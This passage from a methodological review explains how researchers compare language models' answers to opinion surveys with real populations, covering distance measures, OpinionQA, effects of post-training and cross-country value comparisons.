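| Restricted reasoning | Reasoning, then one option in that format | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Stated distribution | The option with the highest stated percentage | 0.41 | 0.60 |
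| Open reply, sorted | The option the same model assigns to its own reply | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Open reply, then percentages | The option with the highest percentage after the reply | 0.45 | 0.69 |

First-token probabilities did badly even in large models, and the prefix barely helped. Restricted choice also uses next-token probabilities, with the software filling in a field in a short data record and allowing only valid options. Its agreement was much higher, which is hard to explain if token probabilities are unreliable in themselves. The text before the answer probably matters a great deal, and Ahnert and colleagues suggest that the restricted formats resemble tasks used in post-training.

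Accuracy is separate from agreement, and the most accurate method depended on the goal. Restricted choice was best at predicting how a particular person answered on the three elections. Stated distributions were best, on average over the four surveys, at matching the distribution within a group, such as women or people from one state. In the 2016 election, they were the only method that did better than first-token probabilities, though the difference was not significant.

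A stated distribution for one person expresses the model's uncertainty about her, since she voted only once. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) raises the same issue for "decision models", which return answer probabilities by default, so the analyst still has to turn each distribution into one answer per respondent. Meister and colleagues instead asked about whole groups. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, therefore warns that the two studies compare different units and have different objectives.

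Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate people. Their advice doesn't cover the models' own alignment, which they say was beyond their scope. Their low agreement figures are still a reason for caution when reading a model's default opinions from letter probabilities, because an opinion that changes with the format is hard to attribute to the model.

### Why post-training concentrates the answers

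In nearly all of these comparisons the models were post-trained, and their letters and repeated choices were too concentrated. Hu and colleagues explain this by the difference between the two stages of training. A base model learns to predict text, and it pays a heavy penalty whenever it gives almost no probability to something that people do write. It therefore has to leave room for every common opinion. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead raises the probability of replies that earn a high reward. Usually a second term keeps the model from moving too far from where it started, and the ideal result is then

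$$\sigma(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of reply $y$ before this stage, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier probabilities. The formula amounts to adding $r(y)/\beta$ to each reply's log probability. Suppose a model starts at 60% for one answer and 40% for another, the first earns 1 point more reward, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 7.39, or about 11, so a mild preference among raters changes the split to 92% and 8%.

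In practice, a model only approximates this ideal. Training penalises it more for producing low-reward replies than for leaving out acceptable ones, so it can drop a minority view with little penalty. Because raters rarely judge answers to survey questions, the theory explains a general tendency but doesn't predict which opinion will dominate.

The theory fits Hu and colleagues' finding that post-training helps less the more people disagree (correlation −0.942). They also split the effect of post-training on their 100-point score into two parts. A direct effect, probably from better instruction following, added 6.46 points, and the loss of entropy subtracted 1.74. But only the post-trained models stated percentages, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of stating percentages.

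Grief-Albert and colleagues separated the two by testing three pairs of models both ways. They used 59 four-option questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey, and asked about Americans in general and about six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. In what they call emulation, a model answered each question freely 100 times as an individual, and the judge sorted the answers. Base models continued an interview after the word "PARTICIPANT", while post-trained models were told to simulate a participant. In what they call estimation, the models stated percentages.

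The table gives two errors for each condition. The first is the share of probability that would have to move, and the second also counts how many steps along the answer scale it would have to move.

| Model | Stated percentages: share | Stated percentages: steps | Aggregated answers: share | Aggregated answers: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.236 | 0.492 | 0.263 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.703 |
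| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.605 | 0.248 | 0.415 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.603 | 0.372 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.460 | 0.274 | 0.443 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.347 | 0.427 | 0.643 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | 0.267 | – | – |
| Uniform baseline | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

When the researchers aggregated individual answers, the base model beat its post-trained partner in every pair and for every group. The post-trained models' free answers shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences as the base models' answers, even though the researchers had raised the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5. When asked for percentages, the post-trained models generally did better. The exception is Olmo 3 7B. Post-training cut its error from 0.235 to 0.175 for Americans in general but raised it from 0.268 to 0.370 for very conservative Americans.

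Base models are better at producing varied text. They also kept the differences between groups at about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. But base models aren't the best source of accurate percentages. By the first measure, their aggregated answers beat the uniform baseline in only 11 of 21 comparisons, and the post-trained 32B model's stated percentages were more accurate than any model's aggregated answers.

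In an appendix, Grief-Albert and colleagues repeated the test with letter probabilities on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Base models again did better than post-trained ones at every size. But the largest base model did little better than a uniform distribution, possibly because of a stronger preference for certain answer positions. This is why they used free answers in the main study. So the advantage of base models doesn't depend on the judge, but in the letter version it may depend on how strong each model's position preferences are.

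Developers of the leading commercial models don't release the base versions, so nobody outside can test whether the same trade-off holds for them.

### What a model would answer and what it knows about people

A model's stated distribution resembles a political scientist's answer when she is asked how Americans voted in 2016 and gives the percentages for each candidate. The letter probabilities are closer to her answer when she is asked how she voted herself. Neither answer is a mistake, but they respond to different questions, so one can't replace the other.

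Liu and colleagues compare the letter probabilities, which they call the behaviour distribution, with the stated percentages, which they call the knowledge distribution. When three open-weight models answered WVS questions as people from particular countries, the top answers of the two distributions differed on 37% of the questions. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the stated distributions scored between 0.84 and 0.88 against human answers from 66 countries and regions, while the letter probabilities scored between 0.77 and 0.80. The two did about equally well on how close their top answer was to the most popular human answer, so the stated distributions scored higher because of their shape.

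Even a well-shaped distribution can produce misleading matches. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to OLMo-3.1-32B's stated distribution, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. They matched because Mongolians' answers to these questions and the model's percentages were both spread nearly evenly. For the same reason, near-uniform letter probabilities looked closest to divided groups.

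Liu and colleagues propose a weighted mix of the two distributions:

$$D = w\,D_{\text{letters}} + (1 - w)\,D_{\text{stated}}$$

They choose $w$ to keep the mix close to the stated distribution, with a penalty whenever the mix and the letters have different top answers. A small weight on the letters is often enough to make the top answers match. Suppose the letter probabilities for four options are 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and the model states 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%. With $w$ = 0.2, the mix is 42%, 33%, 17% and 8%, which keeps the letters' top answer first and still looks like a divided population.

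They fitted the weight on four fifths of the questions in each dataset and tested it on the rest. Across six models and three datasets, the weighted distribution's top answer matched the letters' top answer 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for the stated distributions alone. The error against the human answers rose from 28.8% to 33.8%. The average entropy was 0.73, close to people's 0.75, compared with 0.32 for the letters and 0.85 for the stated distributions.

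The mix also changed which countries the models resembled. On average across the six models, Mongolia fell 11 places in the ranking, while Germany rose 12 and the Netherlands 15. A researcher could make a model look more or less Western by changing how they read the distribution. To decide which ranking was better, Liu and colleagues gave the models a quiz on everyday culture in 11 of the countries and checked whether models more closely resembled the countries they scored higher on. The mix gave the highest correlation in 7 of 12 cases. This is weak support, since a model can answer questions about Iran accurately without matching Iranian opinions.

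It is also unclear what the mix measures. Its values are neither the probabilities the model gives its answers nor the percentages it states, and their agreement with the letter probabilities rises because the fitting rewards it. The researchers counted agreement and accuracy as equally important, and a different balance would give a different weight. The letter probabilities also describe the model's "behaviour" only under a prompt that demanded a reply of exactly one character. Wang and colleagues found that such replies can differ from what a model writes when it is free to explain or decline.

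Stated distributions always describe a particular population, which is the main difficulty with using them to study WEIRD values. If the prompt names no population, the model has to assume one. Liu and colleagues told the model to rely on its "understanding of how humans may respond". If the resulting percentages match the United States, the model may be treating Americans as typical humans. That bias would be worth knowing about, but it would not show that the model gives American answers when asked for its own view.

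Some errors stay the same whichever method is used. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) found that models told to combine two traits, such as a person's sex and religion, mostly answered as if they had been given only one. The rate of this error stayed between 75% and 83% in five model families, whether the models stated counts, played one respondent at a time or had their answer probabilities read directly. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had GPT-6 Sol answer survey questions as 640 invited personas. The mismatch with the real population persisted when the researchers added a neutral option, used labelled choices in balanced order or asked for ratings.

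| Purpose | Suitable method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what users would read when they ask for the model's view | Many free replies, sorted by a judge | Refusals as a separate category; the judge's agreement with people |
| Learn which option a model picks when it has to choose | Order-averaged letter probabilities | Option mass; agreement with written answers |
| The same, for a model that returns only text | Repeated single choices | Number of requests; temperature; option order |
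| Learn what a model knows about a population's opinions | Stated distribution for a named population | Uniform baseline; agreement between models |
| Predict one person's answer | Restricted choice in a fixed format | Agreement across option formats |
| Produce varied replies like those of a population | Free replies from a base model | Share of usable replies; match with real survey data |

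## Measuring the distance between a model and a population

Whichever method produced the model's distribution, a researcher still has to calculate how far it is from real people's answers. The result depends on how she combines thousands of questionnaires into one reference distribution and on which distance measure she uses.

### Building the reference distribution

The simplest reference distribution counts every respondent once, as Durmus and colleagues' formula does. But samples rarely match the population, so survey organisations give each respondent a weight. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* applies these weights to the WVS:

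$$P_s(r \mid q) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, \mathbf{1}\{x_i = r\}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of respondent $i$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x_i = r\}$ is 1 if she gave answer $r$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose graduates are 40% of a sample but 25% of the population, and 80% of graduates support a policy, compared with 40% of everyone else. Unweighted, support is 56%. With a weight of 0.625 for each graduate and 1.25 for everyone else, it falls to 50%. Without weights, a model that answers like graduates would look closer to the population than it is.

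Survey respondents who don't answer pose another problem. Santurkar and colleagues drop refusals, while several of Durmus and colleagues' published prompts keep "DK/Refused" as an option. Either choice can affect a comparison between countries. If 30% of a country's respondents agree, 20% disagree and 50% don't know, dropping the last group makes it look as if 60% of the country agrees. Keeping that group makes a model that rarely picks "don't know" look distant from any country where many people do.

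Pooling a whole country's answers also hides its internal divisions, a simplification that Durmus and colleagues acknowledge. Grouping several countries together hides even more. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* combines Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey into one "Middle Eastern" group. The WVS interviews at least 1,200 people in each country, whatever its size, so unless the weights also correct for population, Cyprus counts about as much as Egypt.

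### Four distances for a single question

Write $h_i$ for the share of people who chose option $i$ and $m_i$ for the model's share. The error in several of the comparisons above, the share of probability that would have to move, is the total variation distance:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |h_i - m_i|$$

It ignores how far the probability has to move. Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, multiplies each share by the number of steps it moves along the answer scale. For options one step apart, it can be computed from the cumulative shares $H_k$ and $M_k$, the totals for the first $k$ of $N$ options:

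$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} |H_k - M_k|$$

Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from information theory. It measures how much more surprising people's answers are, on average, to someone who expects the model's distribution than to someone who knows the real one:

$$KL(h \,\|\, m) = \sum_i h_i \log_2 \frac{h_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence changes if the people and the model are swapped, so a study has to state which direction it used. The divergence is also infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that anyone chose, which happens easily when the model's probabilities are estimated from a limited number of replies.

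Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $a = (h + m)/2$. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$JS = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} KL(h \,\|\, a) + \tfrac{1}{2} KL(m \,\|\, a)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Durmus and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get their similarity score, though they note that their method would work with any other measure.

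### When the measure changes the verdict

Suppose a model puts all its probability on the second of four options, (0, 1, 0, 0). In country X, people split evenly between the first two options, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). In country Y, 55% choose the second and 45% the fourth, (0, 0.55, 0, 0.45).

| Measure | Distance to X | Distance to Y | Nearer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.45 | Y |
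| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.56 | 0.52 | Y |
| Kullback–Leibler, people relative to model | Infinite | Infinite | Neither |
| Kullback–Leibler, model relative to people | 1.00 | 0.86 | Y |
| Wasserstein | 0.5 | 0.9 | X |

Y is closer by total variation because 45% of its probability has to move, compared with 50% for X. But X's probability has to move only one step, from the second option to the first, while Y's has to move two. The Wasserstein distances are therefore 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for X and 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 for Y.

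If the options run from "very important" to "not at all important", X is the more sensible match for the model. Everyone in X rates the matter as important, as the model's answers do, while nearly half of the people in Y rate it as not at all important. Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance because it accounts for how far apart the answers are. Total variation does not, so if everyone answers "A great deal", it gives the same error to a model that answers "A fair amount" as to one that answers "Not at all".

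Other questions have answer options with no natural order. One of Durmus and colleagues' questions asks whom people would trust most to stop killings in another country, and the options include France, Germany, China and Japan. Wasserstein distance would treat China as closer to Germany than to Japan only because of their positions in the list. Total variation or Jensen–Shannon distance suits this question, and Y would be the nearer country. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* objects to Wasserstein distance because multiple-choice options often have no meaningful spacing. This objection is good for lists of countries but weak for agreement scales.

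Wasserstein distance requires assumptions even on an ordered scale. Numbering the options 1 to 4 makes the step from "agree" to "disagree" as large as the step from "strongly agree" to "agree", although only the first goes from agreement to disagreement. Some options also don't fit the sequence. When "Neither good nor bad" is listed after "Very good" and "Very bad", Santurkar and colleagues number it 1.5, between "Very good" at 1 and "Very bad" at 2.

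Wasserstein distance also penalizes a model only lightly for favouring middle answers. If half a country chooses the first of four options and half the last, a model that always gives the second has a Wasserstein distance of 1.5, the same as a model that always gives the first, even though nobody in the country chose the second. Total variation distinguishes the two models, since it is 1 for the model that always gives the second option and 0.5 for the one that always gives the first. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example of a model favouring a middle answer. On a ten-point question about religion, the model put 90% of its probability on 5, while the most common answer among middle-aged American men was 10, with 37%.

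Surveys contain questions with ordered and unordered options, so some studies use two measures. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses Wasserstein distance for ordered options, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1, and total variation for the rest. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) uses Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered traits and Wasserstein distance where order matters. Each choice is sensible for individual questions, but averaging across them gives similar mistakes different weights. If everyone gives the same answer and the model puts all its probability on the option next to it, the distance is 0.11 on a ten-point scale and 1 on an unordered list.

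*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) instead averages normalised Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distances with equal weight. In the two-country example, this gives 0.36 for X and 0.41 for Y, so X is nearer. Y would be nearer if Wasserstein distance had less than about 21% of the weight. The ranking can therefore still depend on how the two measures are weighted, so readers need to see both distances.

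The choice of distance measure can also affect real results. When Grief-Albert and colleagues aggregated base models' free answers, the models beat a uniform distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 of 21 by total variation. The models often chose a wrong answer near the right one, which counts as a much smaller error under Wasserstein distance.

### Means, ranks and positions on the map

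A position on the cultural map is a summary of average answers, and the distance between a model and a country is the ordinary straight-line distance between their points:

$$d = \sqrt{(x_{\text{model}} - x_{\text{country}})^2 + (y_{\text{model}} - y_{\text{country}})^2}$$

This distance has no natural unit, because it depends on how the researcher scaled the axes. It also doesn't capture polarisation. If a country's answers are distributed (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) and a model's are distributed (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), both have a mean of 2.5, so this question would put them in the same place on a map. But they have no answer in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. Their Wasserstein distance is also 1, out of a possible 3.

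The difference between two means cannot exceed the Wasserstein distance. The difference equals the distance when all the probability has to move in the same direction, as in the example of X and Y, where the means differ by 0.5 and 0.9. A large distance on the map is therefore good evidence that the answers differ, but a small one can also occur when opposite errors cancel out.

Rank correlation answers yet another question, which is whether the model puts populations in the right order. For $n$ populations without ties, Spearman's version is

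$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a population's rank in the model's answers and its rank in the survey. It discards the size of every difference. If religion is very important to 20%, 50% and 80% of people in three countries, and the model gives 40%, 41% and 42%, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the last figure is wrong by 38 points. Rank correlation suits ordered or unordered options, as long as each population has a single number to rank.

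Grief-Albert and colleagues calculated the total variation distance between every pair of six American groups, once from people's answers and once from a model's, and ranked the 15 pairs by distance each time. The two rankings correlated at 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and at 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained ones. This tests whether a model reproduces which pairs of groups disagree most, which an average error per group can't show.

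All the distances between distributions compare answers to one question at a time, so a model can do well on them and still combine opinions in ways that people don't. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested this with 193 WVS questions and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. It compared two ways of getting a small model, Phi-3-mini, to answer like a member of each group. One was to prompt the model to do so, and the other was to use OpinionGPT, versions of the same model trained on Reddit posts from each group. For every pair of questions whose answers could be averaged, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two average answers across the groups, then compared these correlations with those in the human data.

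| Source of the answers | Correlation with the human pattern |
|---|---|
| The other half of the WVS respondents | 0.999 |
| Phi-3-mini with group prompts | 0.158 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 |
| Human averages shuffled between groups | −0.004 |

OpinionGPT had been closer to people on single questions for eight of the ten groups, but it did worse here. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) simulated 85 participants in 252 ways and found a similar conflict. Set-ups that matched people well on one criterion, such as the distribution of scores, often did badly on another, such as the ranking of participants. Researchers who pick the measure after seeing the results can therefore pick one that supports the conclusion they want.

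| Measure | Ordered options | Unordered options | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Usable, but ignores the order | Yes | Counts near misses as full errors |
| Wasserstein | Yes | No | Assumes equal steps; lenient towards middle answers |
| Jensen–Shannon | Usable, but ignores the order | Yes | Its values have no simple meaning |
| Kullback–Leibler | Usable, but ignores the order | Yes | Has a direction; can be infinite |
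| Map distance | Yes, through averages | No | Hides polarisation |

### OpinionQA

Much of the later work followed the approach of OpinionQA, a data set from Santurkar and colleagues. Its 1,498 questions come from 15 Pew polls between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns to driverless cars. Each poll had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents, whose weighted answers provide reference distributions for Americans as a whole and for 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models, with 350 million to 178 billion parameters, all of which are now outdated.

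The researchers read each model's distribution from the option letters and scored its agreement with a group as

$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( 1 - \frac{W_q}{N_q - 1} \right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $W_q$ is the Wasserstein distance on question $q$, and $N_q$ is the number of answer options for that question, excluding "Refused". The largest possible distance is $N_q - 1$ steps, so the score runs from 0 to 1. In the two-country example, X would score 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83 and Y would score 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.70.

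No model matched Americans as a whole well, and most of those trained with human feedback did worse than the base models. In a check with shuffled options, the four base models scored 0.80 to 0.81, and OpenAI's four feedback-trained models scored 0.66 to 0.71. The groups that each model matched best also changed:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
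| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.750 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.716 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. But text-davinci-003 was further from every group in the table than davinci was, including postgraduates. Its score was 0.059 lower for postgraduates and 0.117 lower for people who hadn't finished high school, so it shifted towards postgraduates only relative to less educated people. The comparison also isn't a clean before-and-after test, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a base model other than davinci. AI21 Labs' feedback-trained model still resembled the base models.

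The favoured groups resemble the workers described in OpenAI's paper on an earlier feedback-trained model, who were mostly young and often had college degrees. Santurkar and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the workers caused the shift, because OpenAI hasn't published who rated its commercial models. Differences in how evenly each group's answers are spread across the options could instead explain the pattern, at least for the base models.

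Text-davinci-003 scored low partly because it typically gave more than 99% of the probability to one option. To see whose majority view it was giving, the researchers sharpened each group's distribution until nearly all of it lay on the most popular answer. The model matched these sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates much better than their real ones. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. If the researchers had compared only top answers, the model would have seemed highly representative of Democrats.

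Telling most models which group to imitate improved their match to that group only modestly, and by about the same amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. Their prompts identified the group through an earlier survey answer, a short biography or an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they kept whichever of the three results came closest to the group, which favored the models. With these prompts, text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 for liberals and 0.748 for conservatives.

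A model's closest group also varied by topic. The group that a model matched best overall was its best match on individual topics only 39% to 62% of the time. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were liberal on most topics, were closer to conservatives on religion.

### What counts as close

A score of 0.80 is hard to interpret without reference points, because a score near 0 requires people and the model to be at opposite ends of the scale on almost every question. The first reference point is a uniform distribution. On 59 economic questions from one of OpinionQA's 15 polls, Grief-Albert and colleagues found an average Wasserstein distance of 0.547 between a uniform distribution and Americans in general. With four options per question, this converts to a score of 0.82. The base models, which scored 0.80 to 0.81, may therefore do no better than a uniform distribution, though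 the two figures cover different sets of questions. The same conversion gives 0.92 for the percentages that Claude Opus 4.6 stated.

The baseline has to spread its probability evenly across each question's options. Santurkar and colleagues describe a baseline that picks one option at random, which is much easier to beat. If people's answers split 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% across four options, the even distribution scores 0.93, while a random pick scores 0.58 on average.

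The second reference point is the distance between groups of people. Santurkar and colleagues found that all 60 groups were closer to the general population than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as little as Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other on climate change. This comparison gives readers a familiar scale, but it uses the models' average over all subjects and people's disagreement on one of the most divisive subjects.

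The measure also compares a single model with a whole group, whose answers naturally vary. If the public again splits 30–30–20–20, one person who chooses the second option scores 0.70, about what text-davinci-003 scored for many groups. An ordinary American would also score poorly, so the measure is fair only if we treat the model as a population.

Comparing people with people can also show that the distance between models and people isn't as large as it looks. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared the labels that models and people gave to passages of text. The total variation distance between a group of models and the human labellers was 0.49, close to the 0.45 between two halves of the human labels. Randomised model labels were 0.75 from the human ones.

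The third reference point is the survey's sampling error. Even a model that matched a population exactly would differ from a sample of it. For four equally popular options, simple random sampling alone produces an average total variation distance of about 0.02 with 1,200 respondents, 0.04 with 350 and 0.18 with 15. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* contrasts groups of 15 and 350 WVS respondents, and a model that is 0.15 from the smaller group may exactly match the population that group was drawn from. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this error, because distances can't be negative and so can't cancel out. The error may have slightly lowered OpinionQA's scores for small groups such as Orthodox Christians and Hindus.

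The errors on different questions aren't independent either, because the same people answered them. If a sample has too many churchgoers, its answers about God, abortion and divorce will all be skewed. A researcher can estimate the uncertainty in a country's score by redrawing the respondents at random many times, keeping each person's answers together, and recalculating the score each time. Grief-Albert and colleagues redrew the questions instead, which indicates whether a result would hold for other questions but not whether it would hold for other respondents.

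*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* replaces the distance with a significance test. The test pools the human and model answers to a question, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and repeats this many times. If the real difference is larger than at least 95% of the random ones, the two distributions count as different. GPT-3.5-Turbo was told to answer 498 contentious OpinionQA questions as a member of each demographic group. For every group, its answers differed significantly from the human answers on at least 75% of the questions.

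A significance test accounts for sampling error, but it doesn't show whether a difference is large enough to matter. The study's second test uses the largest gap between the cumulative shares. With 100 answers on each side, that gap must exceed 19 percentage points to be significant, but 2 points are enough with 10,000. Researchers can collect as many model answers as they want, and large surveys supply thousands of human ones, so such a test will eventually reject almost any model. It is more informative to report a distance with its margin of error, alongside the same distance for a uniform distribution and for another group of people.

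## Which countries the models' answers resemble

Several studies have measured how closely models' answers match those of people in dozens of countries. The closest countries are usually Western or rich, but they vary by study, and even the closest country's answers can differ greatly from the model's. Two of the studies used the models' answer probabilities, while the others used answers that the models wrote.

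### Evidence from answer probabilities

Durmus and colleagues built the best-known test, GlobalOpinionQA, from the 2,556 Pew and WVS questions described earlier. They asked one post-trained Anthropic model the questions in the surveys' own wording and recorded the probability it gave each answer option. They then averaged their similarity score over the questions for each country. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

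Even a country with high similarity to the model could answer very differently from it. On the choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy 1.35%, compared with 41% for Americans and 83% for Russians. The model was closer to the Americans, but the gap was still about 40 points, almost as large as the 42-point gap between Americans and Russians.

In a second experiment, the researchers began each question with "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" and tried six countries. On average, this made the model's answers most similar to those of the named country, such as China or Russia. Its answers to individual questions could still be badly wrong. About 31% of both Americans and Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked about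 a Russian, so it went from underestimating the figure by 30 points to overestimating it by 43. It gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose that answer. In its written reply, the model explained that Russians hold conservative views and that Orthodox Christianity forbids sex outside marriage.

In the third experiment, the model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations. Translation did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Its answers to the Russian questions were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. One question was whether people should be allowed to call publicly for violent protests. When the prompt was in English and requested a Turk's answer, the model's answer was that the government should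 be able to prevent such statements, the view of 57% of Turks. When the prompt was in Turkish and named no country, its answer supported free speech.

Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), took the WEIRD label apart. They read the option probabilities of GPT-3.5 Instruct on 47 WVS questions about social values and measured the Wasserstein distance to 64 countries and territories. They chose this older model because newer ones such as GPT-4 refused more often and gave extreme probabilities. Then they gave each country a separate score for each letter of the acronym:

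- Western: yes or no, following the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations
- Educated: average years of schooling
- Industrialised: a United Nations index of industrial performance
- Rich: national income per person
- Democratic: a rating of political rights

Each of the five WEIRD traits, taken alone, predicted a smaller distance from the model. But rich countries also tend to be educated and democratic, so the researchers put all five traits into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. Only Rich (−0.47) and Western (−0.32) still predicted a smaller distance. Qi and colleagues call Rich the strongest predictor, though it is hard to compare the effects of a yes-or-no variable and a continuous one. Their definition of "Western" is also debatable, since it includes the Philippines.

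Naming the country in the prompt reduced the distances a little and weakened the advantage of rich and Western countries without removing it. With the country named, the researchers grouped the countries by how well the model matched them on each question. The model matched two of the four groups clearly better than the rest. One contained English-speaking countries and parts of Western Europe and Latin America. The other, which the model matched about as well, contained Russia and the main East Asian societies. A study that compared only Americans with Japanese or Chinese people could therefore have missed the bias against poorer countries.

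Johnson's results for PaLM are broadly similar. All three models are now old, and few of the newest commercial models can be tested the same way.

### Evidence from written answers

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues asked one of OpenAI's GPT models each WVS question 1,000 times, to get roughly as many answers as a national sample provides. They compared its answers on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. A cluster analysis, which groups the most similar sets of answers, placed the model closest to the United States and Uruguay. The next closest group included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were the farthest away.

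Their main result is that the model tended to track people's answers less well in nations that were culturally more distant from the United States. For each nation, they calculated how well the model's answers tracked people's average answers across all the questions. The correlation between this figure and cultural distance from the United States was −.70 across the 49 nations for which the distance was available.

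The −.70 correlation may partly reflect shared data, because the cultural distances also come from WVS answers. A model that answers even somewhat like Americans will tend to differ from people who differ from Americans on the same survey. Correlations with measures from outside the survey avoid this problem. Two of these were stronger, at .85 for both the United Nations' Human Development Index and the logarithm of income per person, while the correlation with the share of people online was .69. Like Qi and colleagues' regression, these results suggest that wealth matters at least as much as being Western.

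Atari and colleagues also gave the model a task used to study thinking styles. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person can pair hair with beard because both are in one category, or hair with shampoo because people use them together. WEIRD subjects choose the category pairing more often, and so did the model. Its answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This is useful evidence about how the model groups words, but not much evidence about its values.

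Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed OpenAI's models on the cultural map. The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024 covers five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The researchers asked the models the ten questions behind the map and compared their answers with those of 107 countries and territories. They averaged each model's answers over ten wordings of the prompt, except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could test more than one.

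| Model | Nearest on the map (distance) | Farthest (distance) | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21) | Jordan (4.10) | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28) | Jordan (4.34) | 2.71 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86), Iceland (0.97) | Jordan (4.19) | 2.69 | 1.65 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58) | Jordan (5.14) | 3.35 | 2.83 |
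| GPT-3 | – | – | 2.39 | 2.11 |

The standard prompt was "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." If a model had followed this literally, its answers would have been near the middle of the map rather than next to Finland. The result therefore shows how the models answered as an average human, which may differ from how they would answer if asked for their own view. Qi and colleagues' default prompt has the same limitation, because it asked for an average person in an unnamed country. Durmus and colleagues avoided this by including only the survey question in their default prompt.

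Naming the country brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of people in 71% of the countries, and GPT-4-turbo's in 81%. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. Exaggeration is a likely reason for the increases, as in the Russian example, where naming the country moved the model's answers past those of actual Russians.

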